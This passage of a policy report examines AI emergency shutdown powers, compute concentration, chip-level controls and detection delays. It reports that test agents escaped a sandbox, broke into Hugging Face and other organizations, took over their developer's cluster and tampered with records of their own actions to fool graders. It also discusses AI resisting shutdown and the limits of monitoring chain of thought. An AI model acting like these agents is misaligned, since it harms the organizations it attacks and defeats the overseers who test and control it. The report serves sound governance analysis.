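| Who decides | Head of the FAA | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| Necessary finding | An emergency exists, in the Administrator's opinion | The technology is essential to national security | A covered incident has occurred |
| What the order covers | One aircraft type, for US airlines and in US territory | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Anything from one account to a whole system |
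| Penalty for defiance | Loss of operating certificate | Criminal and civil penalties | Up to $20 million a day |
| Way to challenge it | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | Disputed legal basis | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or federal appeals court within 60 days |

The bill probably would not have authorized the June shutdown. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness while testing Fable 5, but nobody had reported an incident of any of the four kinds. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu describes a power to act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but under the bill an order requires an actual incident. A credible risk matters only when the department decides what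 abilities companies must maintain.

Fable 5 might also have fallen outside the bill because it had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in 2025. On a literal reading, Anthropic could not have met the revenue test for it. But officials might count revenue from all the Claude models together, and the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year, so this gap would be easy to close.

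Lieu's main example is an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast and opponents of the bill have pointed out that it may not cover that incident either, because the agent was in a structured test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once the agent is inside another company's servers. The bill's wording leaves this open, perhaps because its drafters did not have such a case in mind. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

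The bill's time limits are also long for an emergency law. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the secretary could not order a stop before then unless someone else alerted the government. The bill sets no deadline for carrying out a shutdown, though an order could include one. If a shutdown failed because of a technical defect, the company would have 30 days after discovering the defect to correct it before the failure counted as a violation. Unlike the military's plan for clearing US airspace, which requires a yearly drill, the bill requires no drills, so officials might first discover such a defect when they needed a shutdown.

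The $20 million daily penalty would far exceed the revenue of the smallest companies covered, which might earn only $1.4 million a day from a model. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more than the fine each day it disobeyed. The bill also lets the attorney general seek a court order, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

The bill's clearest advantage over the June directive is its legal basis. It would give officials explicit authority over hosted models, whatever the user's nationality, and options short of a complete shutdown. It would not obviously help them act faster, because it would add two consultations and require a more demanding finding. In June, one department acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, without a formal review by others.

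### What other powers exist or are under discussion?

A broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also contains an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. The bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would mainly require developers to publish information about risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable protection against catastrophe by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. An official applying that test could consider a danger that had not yet caused any incident.

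As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, so states might still be able to authorize them. In November Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but no revised bill text has followed. Lieu has said he would reject any bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

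The European Union already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the law sets no timetable for emergencies. Like EASA's suspension of the MAX, a European order would apply only within Europe. But a company that could not separate its European users from the rest might have to shut a model down everywhere, as Anthropic did.

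A government can also get a developer to restrict a model by asking. In June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios. A presidential order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show officials new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The threat of another letter may therefore give officials more influence than the law clearly grants them.

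### Who should be able to pull the switch, and when?

Lieu argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He thinks officials improvised in June with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also calls for intermediate remedies. The criticism is slightly overstated, because a licensing rule can distinguish between customers, and the government used it two weeks later to restore Mythos 5 to some of them. But on the night of June 12, Anthropic had no workable choice but a complete shutdown.

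Supporters also point out that US regulators can already order recalls of dangerous food, toys and cars. Lieu cites polling in which 86 percent of voters wanted AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that companies can stop a model they have lost control of, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The June shutdown does not show whether they could, because Anthropic only had to stop serving a model that was not resisting.

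The critics' first concern is what would trigger a shutdown. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that it is dangerously unclear who may shut off AI, what they may shut off and when. Lieu and Moran's bill answers the first two questions reasonably well, but not the third. Its trigger is too narrow because officials who see a danger coming would have to wait for an incident. It is also very broad in other ways, because concealment and loss of control can qualify without causing any harm. Lieu mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April. If a system covered by the bill did that, an official could arguably call it a loss of control and order a nationwide shutdown, subject only to the requirement that the response be proportionate.

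The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that development cost and revenue are poor measures of how dangerous an AI agent is. That is true, but officials can check both before an emergency. Aviation regulators also use rough categories, and the bill lets the department refine its definitions.

A second worry is that a government could abuse this power. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it acted. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. CEPA criticized officials for disabling a model the government had reviewed before launch, and for doing so within a day of a corporate complaint and while in litigation with Anthropic. A White House official told Axios that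 the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the decision.

There is no public proof that officials acted out of hostility, and Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But the episode shows why a private letter is a bad way to settle such suspicions. Outsiders could not see the evidence, and a future complaint might come from a competitor. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

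Lieu and Moran's bill gives companies some protection, since the secretary would have to report each order to Congress and the company could go to court. But a petition to the secretary would not suspend the order, and the secretary could take five days to answer. A company that filed at the last moment could have its model offline for a week before its petition was refused. Letting an appeal suspend the order would protect companies better but defeat the order's purpose in a real emergency. The FAA's emergency power involves the same compromise.

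Foreign customers have a further reason to worry, because the June order cut off US allies as well as adversaries. Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a European bank or ministry choosing an AI supplier still has to consider what Washington could do in future.

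The CyberScoop article makes a more technical objection, that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year. The comparison is weak for hosted models, because the bill would not give the government its own connection to a company's servers, and any company that runs a model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did without such a law. The objection would be stronger if officials required a remote switch in software that runs on customers' own machines.

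The harm to people who depend on a model is a more serious problem. As companies build AI agents into banking, power and water systems, a sudden shutdown could itself cause an emergency. The June case is little reassurance, because Fable 5 was three days old and customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Even so, Greenberg Traurig warned of interruptions for companies that had built Fable 5 into their products, especially those whose software automatically switched to the newest model. Shutting off a model that thousands of organizations had used for a year would probably be much more disruptive.

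When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier model. But the emergency section requires the secretary only to act in proportion to the incident, not to weigh that risk before giving an order. The bill also has no priority list like the one in the military's plan for clearing US airspace. A hospital or power company that relied on a suspended model would have no right to keep access longer than other users unless the department's rules gave it one.

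## Is there one place from which all AI could be stopped?

No company or government can stop all AI from one place. A few American companies could turn off the most capable models and most of the world's AI chips, but each would have to act separately. Models only a few months behind the best would keep running on computers that none of these companies control.

An AI kill switch is any technical or legal mechanism for stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes levels at which one could work, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Who has technical control depends on the level, and it may not be the model's developer. Each level allows narrow and broad interventions. A network operator can block one internet address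 or many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

AI has no equivalent of the FAA's Command Center, so an official facing an AI incident would first have to work out where it was coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that intervention, and how to contact them.

### How concentrated is AI?

A few large firms own most of the world's AI compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter.

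The companies that make the leading models often rent their computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million.

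Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million chips, roughly 38 percent of the 16 million or so that were probably operating worldwide. If chips take longer to install than that estimate assumes, only about 12 million were running and the share was 51 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably under half.

The rest probably runs smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. Few emergencies would require stopping all of that. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, so halting a few developers may stop a larger share of the world's AI in future.

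Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of that year. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

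Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so China's five percent share was roughly a million, nearly as much as Anthropic was using. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If only the United States halted AI, China would still have enough compute to support a leading developer.

### What could each layer stop?

The speeds in this table are rough judgments, because nobody has tried most of these interventions on a large scale.

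| Layer | Who could act | What it reaches | Likely speed | What else stops | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's service | The developer | One company's hosted models | Minutes to hours | Products built on those models | Copies on computers the developer does not run |
| Cloud company | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and smaller firms | Most compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use | Minutes to hours for a known customer | The customer's other work, or many customers' in a broad shutdown | Companies that own their chips |
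| Data center and power | The operator or the electricity supplier | Everything in one building | Minutes, or longer with backup generators | Every other customer in the building | Other sites |
| Chip | The manufacturer or a licensing body, if the design allows it | Only chips built for it | Depends on the design | All work on those chips | Older chips and other makers' chips |
| Network | Internet providers and companies that route web traffic | Whatever people use online | Minutes for one address | Other services on the same route | The model itself, which keeps running |
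| Private hardware | Each owner | An unknown share | No quick method | Whatever the owner uses it for | Any copy whose owner ignores the order |

The developer of a hosted model is usually the quickest to act. Anthropic needed only hours in June 2026. OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face breach in July. Its staff must now pause activity that looks dangerous unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

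However, a developer may not control every copy of its own model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI does not operate. Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's compute. Officials might have to call two or more companies to halt one OpenAI model everywhere.

Cloud companies can stop a developer that refuses to act or has lost control of its own systems. They know who is paying for each machine, but they often know much less about what a customer's model is doing. They could quickly cut off OpenAI if someone told them to, but they might not notice an unauthorized copy of a model running under an unfamiliar customer's name.

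The technology for stopping AI at the data center is largely ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated many possible ways of restricting AI and reported no technical obstacle to controls that a data center applies to its own chips, including switches that turn them off. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

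Cutting the electricity supply is a cruder method. Data centers have backup generators, and some companies are building their own power plants, so the machines might keep running without the grid. The same building may handle records for a hospital or a bank. An operator who disconnects particular chips will usually do less damage than a utility that cuts off the site.

### What happens when a cloud service fails by accident?

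An accidental outage at Amazon on October 20, 2025, gives some idea of what a broad shutdown would disrupt. An error in the company's system for managing internet addresses made a database service in Northern Virginia unreachable. Many of Amazon's other services relied on it, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several banks and the AI search engine Perplexity had trouble.

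Amazon later reported that virtual servers already running when the trouble began kept working normally, although customers had difficulty starting new ones. The effect resembled a ground stop, which prevents takeoffs but lets planes already in the air continue, except that a server can run for months.

The second accident was in the network. On November 18, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or the social network X, although the data centers that ran the models were still working.

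Neither accident came close to stopping all AI. Programs on people's own computers and services that used other suppliers kept running. A deliberate shutdown could be much more precise, because a cloud company can choose which customer to cut off. The accidents are more useful as a warning about the network layer. Blocking the route to a model protects people who would have used it, but the model can keep working on any task that doesn't need the blocked connection.

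### Which models could nobody recall?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies. The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX partly because airlines could not duplicate the aircraft.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. In its September ranking, the four best models were closed and the next four were open.

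If every closed model had gone offline on December 3, people with the right hardware could still have used a model about as capable as the best closed ones of early September. Suppose officials shut down a new closed model because it had a dangerous ability that no other model had. If open-weight developers kept their usual pace, a downloadable model with a similar ability might appear three or four months later. The shutdown would only delay the danger unless governments also restricted open releases.

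Hardware limits who can run the largest of these models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the price at around $30,000 per chip, or $390,000 for the chips alone. A company or a criminal group could afford that, but most people would rent chips.

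Many users rent access to open-weight models from companies that host them. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's interface for programmers was handling at the end of March. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are also used to run Chinese models. An order to American hosts could therefore stop much of the everyday use of open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

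A shutdown from one place would miss people with their own servers, and it would miss small models that run on phones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. No remote order could stop that model, though nobody needs to. Private owners of AI hardware are in much the same position as private pilots at small airports in 2001, because a government cannot reliably check whether they have stopped.

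### Could governments build a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a place or organization that all of an activity must pass through, so blocking it stops the whole activity. AI's closest equivalent is chip manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine that the process requires. Governments could cut off the supply of new chips, but chips already in data centers would keep running. This could slow AI over several years, but it would not help in an emergency that lasted a day.

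Several groups have proposed building controls into the chips or creating an international system for shutting down data centers. Basic location tracking for chips already exists, but an agreed way to halt AI worldwide and chips that need permission to run are still only designs.

Nvidia has confirmed that its AI chips can collect and transmit location data, and a start-up has programmed an H100 to exchange messages with Google data centers around the world, according to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Frankfurt. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. The method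 fails if someone can copy the chip's secret identifying key to another machine and answer from there.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave this kind of tracking their lowest readiness rating, for ideas without a working prototype. They gave their highest rating to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. The start-up's test suggests that simple checks are closer to ready than the lowest rating implies, though a tamper-proof system on millions of chips would be much harder to build.

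Knowing where a chip is does not provide a way to stop it, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress meant to keep exported AI chips from reaching the wrong buyers, would deliberately not add one. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft covers only data center chips and prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" that an AI chip would need in order to run. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS thinks they would have to be much harder to tamper with.

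Expiring licenses would limit how long AI chips could run, as fuel limits how long an aircraft can fly. If each license lasted 30 days and expiry dates were spread evenly, half the chips would still be working 15 days after officials stopped renewing licenses, and the last would stop on day 30. With one-hour licenses, AI would stop faster than aircraft did on September 11, but any failure of the licensing system that lasted an hour would also shut down every licensed chip.

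Older chips would be outside the system. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If it kept tripling every year and all new chips needed a license, unlicensed chips would make up a ninth of total compute after two years, but that would still be as much compute as the whole world had when the rule began.

Critics object to the cost, the potential for abuse and the security risk. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, argued that such controls would be expensive for American chipmakers, make their products less competitive and raise the price of computing worldwide. The argument about competition depends on buyers having alternatives to American chips, and they currently have few. Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much AI compute as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is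 Huawei?*.

A more serious objection is that the switch could be abused. Castro also warned that customers at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 has since given that fear a precedent. The European Union is considering rules that would favor European-owned cloud services, but Lawfare points out that even those may depend on American chips, software and models. A switch in the chip would deepen that dependence and give foreign buyers a strong reason to help Huawei catch up. If they did, the chokepoint would gradually disappear.

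Even supporters of chip controls worry about their security. CNAS (2024) cited the Clipper Chip as a warning, and the comparison fits chip controls much better than it fits hosted models. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licenses could keep forbidden chips running, and anyone who disrupted renewals could shut down permitted ones.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide on demand. They also want a separate "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last for decades. A government could reject the moratorium and still want the ability to stop in an emergency.

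Governments would need to know where the chips are, gather them in a limited number of registered data centers, and let inspectors in. Supporters think this is feasible because large data centers are hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see it. The essay from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies considers a country that hides 200,000 chips inside a mountain and powers them with diesel, which would require about 20 tank trucks to deliver fuel every day.

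That argument applies to training a leading model, which the essay says takes more than 100,000 chips. Running one takes far fewer, and the 13 chips in the earlier example would fit in a small room where no satellite would find them. As researchers make training more efficient, it will also need fewer chips and become easier to hide. The essay says the task gets harder every month.

Barnett and Scher concede that their proposal would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. They also see a moderate risk that it would entrench a bad political order. The proposal would not strictly require a world authority. Countries could in principle halt AI separately under a shared rule, as European countries closed their airspace because of volcanic ash in 2010. The United States and China would both have to take part, because between them they have nearly all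 the leading developers.

### What if the system does not comply?

The discussion so far assumes that the people running an AI system obey an order to stop it, and that the system then stops. On September 11, the hijackers did not obey the order to land. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could similarly fail to stop when ordered.

Such a system might act to prevent a shutdown without being hostile, if continuing to run helped it achieve some other goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as a possibility that depends on the system and the limits on it, and stresses that a capable AI would not necessarily resist.

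A stop command that the system has to carry out would be unreliable if the system were trying to avoid being stopped. Cutting off its power, chips or access does not require its cooperation. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work, and says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may well be true of ordinary business software, but according to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

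Much would depend on where the system was running. Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centers. If it had spread widely across personal computers, they are not sure anyone could shut it down. The last resorts they suggest studying include turning off parts of the electrical grid, which would itself cause a disaster.

Halting ordinary AI work might at least make such a system easier to find, just as clearing the sky would have made a fifth hijacked aircraft easier to spot. An idle data center uses much less electricity than a busy one, so unexplained power use might stand out. This idea is speculative, and a halt would not help find copies on private machines.

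### How does AI compare with aviation?

AI partly has most of the eight features that let aviation stop quickly. They exist for hosted models in large data centers but are weak or missing for downloaded copies.

| Aviation feature | In AI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One authority over the whole system | Absent | No agency has clear power over every developer and cloud company, even within the United States |
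| Live location for nearly every aircraft | Partial | Large data centers are easy to find, but nobody has a live record of which models run where |
| Live channel to each crew | Partial | Officials can call the main developers and cloud companies, but not the unknown users of downloaded models |
| Few licensed operators with reason to obey | Partial | Five companies own 71 percent of compute, but they need no license to run AI, and many smaller operators exist |
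| Safe stopped state within reach | Present | A model does nothing once its chips stop, though services that depend on it may need a backup |
| Operations staff free to act before headquarters decides | Partial | OpenAI's responders can pause its own agents, but no equivalent exists across the industry |
| Violations visible and punishable | Partial | A leading hosted model that stayed online would be obvious, but a private copy could go unnoticed |
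| Flights end by themselves | Partial | A chatbot's answer ends within seconds or minutes, but an agent can work for days and a training run can last for months |

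## Would an AI emergency be noticed in time to order a stop?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI took about nine days to realize that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier without knowing whose models had carried it out. An official who wanted to stop the models at the source would not have known which company to call.

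### Nine days from intrusion to attribution

The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Most times in this table come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
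| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test, which they decide not to stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline for repairs |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems |
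| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI does not give the hour of its discovery on July 20, so the time from first intrusion to attribution was between 8.8 and 9.8 days. The time from July 8, when the agents regained internet access, was 12 to 13 days. Hugging Face starts its count on July 9 because its reconstruction includes what the agents did on other systems before they reached Hugging Face's.

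It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, said the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. But a *Wall Street Journal* report, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, said the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11, the day the attack began. The accounts may describe different moments. According to noze, several security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. Either way, the agents were inside the company's systems for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend.

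Reuters and OpenAI disagree about what led OpenAI to investigate and when it first discussed the breach with Hugging Face, but the dispute does not affect the nine-day figure. Reuters reported that employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, but could not establish why they were looking. OpenAI says an automated alert prompted the investigation. Reuters also said the companies did not discuss the breach until about July 20, according to Paganini (2026), while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report without naming them.

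If OpenAI's date is right, the company called Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed any OpenAI data. OpenAI learned that it had caused the attack three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they had already been canceled because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could probably have identified the source several days earlier by comparing evidence.

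Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing who was responsible, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. From July 13 to July 19, the agents attacked OpenAI's own research network. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time the agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its computers. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On July 29, they shut down another version that they had missed.

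### The warnings before July

OpenAI had three chances to act before the breach. The team that saw unauthorized internet access in late May did not get the message to the leaders who handled the July 5 alert. On June 27 the staff on call correctly traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and let it continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. They repaired it and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

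OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The agents were conspicuous. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, identified about 1,200 agents exchanging messages without permission, of which about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, at high speed, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

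### How long did other incidents go unnoticed?

Other incidents came to light after July, though most had happened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

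| Incident | Earliest activity | Who recognized it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | April | Anthropic, July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | May 13 | An outside researcher, in September | About 17 weeks |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI, July 20 | About 9 days |

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher in the second row, told Reuters that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event in its August report. The researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described, but found no evidence that it had succeeded or was connected to the July breach. OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a public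 library of software packages. Two people familiar with that case said OpenAI employees learned of their agents' role only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found it.

These delays probably understate the problem, because the table can't include undiscovered incidents. But they also include months when nobody was looking. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it searched 141,006 test runs in only two days, because it had kept the records.

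In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic defenses removed it after about an hour, without anyone knowing that an AI was involved. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

### Would it look like September 11 or the 737 MAX?

People noticed the harm almost immediately in both the September 11 attacks and the 737 MAX crashes. On September 11, a controller recognized a hijacking 11 minutes after American 11 stopped answering, and television was showing the damage within the hour. The 737 MAX crashes were public knowledge at once, but regulators disagreed about the cause.

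An AI emergency could resemble September 11 if agents disabled a bank, a hospital or part of the power grid. The victims would notice within minutes. More attacks might be under way, and waiting for an explanation would be dangerous because agents work fast. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on July 11 alone. Officials might be willing to act before they understood the cause, as the Command Center did when it ordered the nationwide ground stop.

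There are more reasons to expect something like the MAX. Computer systems often fail for ordinary reasons, and human criminals break into them every day, so officials would have more familiar explanations to rule out first. On July 16 Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but could not tell whether the agent ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. The developer also holds most of the evidence, as Boeing did in March 2019, and may have already decided that the problem is under control. OpenAI treated the July 5 takeover as a fault it could repair while testing continued, much as the FAA did with the MAX after the Lion Air crash. Even with the evidence available, experts may disagree about how serious it is, as they did in June over the weakness in Fable 5.

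The July incident resembles the 737 MAX case more than September 11, but it was harder to notice than the crashes in either. Two organizations did not know that Claude had been in their systems until Anthropic told them.

A system might also hide what it was doing. The agents in the July incident tampered with records of their own actions to fool the software that graded their tests. OpenAI says the tampering did not alter the logs its monitors read, and it found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people. According to Paganini, one of Reuters' sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, though Reuters could not confirm a link to the breach.

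An AI emergency would probably be hard to understand at first, even if it later became as obvious as September 11. By then officials might still not know which model to stop, and they could not halt everything instead, the way controllers did that day.

### What have the companies changed?

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to review its models' actions and their "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons through a task. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to check for a false alarm before they must pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests if nobody responds, and says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

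If OpenAI had classed the 12:03 alert on July 19 as severe, the rule would have required responders to pause the tests by about 12:33, five hours before they actually began pausing them. The rule might have mattered even more on June 27, when the staff on call understood that agents were misusing an internal service and still decided not to stop the test. Because that alarm was real, the new rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had rated the alert as severe.

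OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was testing against an incident whose details it already knew, with monitors it had tuned to recognize this kind of behavior. A different failure might not set them off. The method also depends on models reasoning honestly in text. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reflect a model's actual aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

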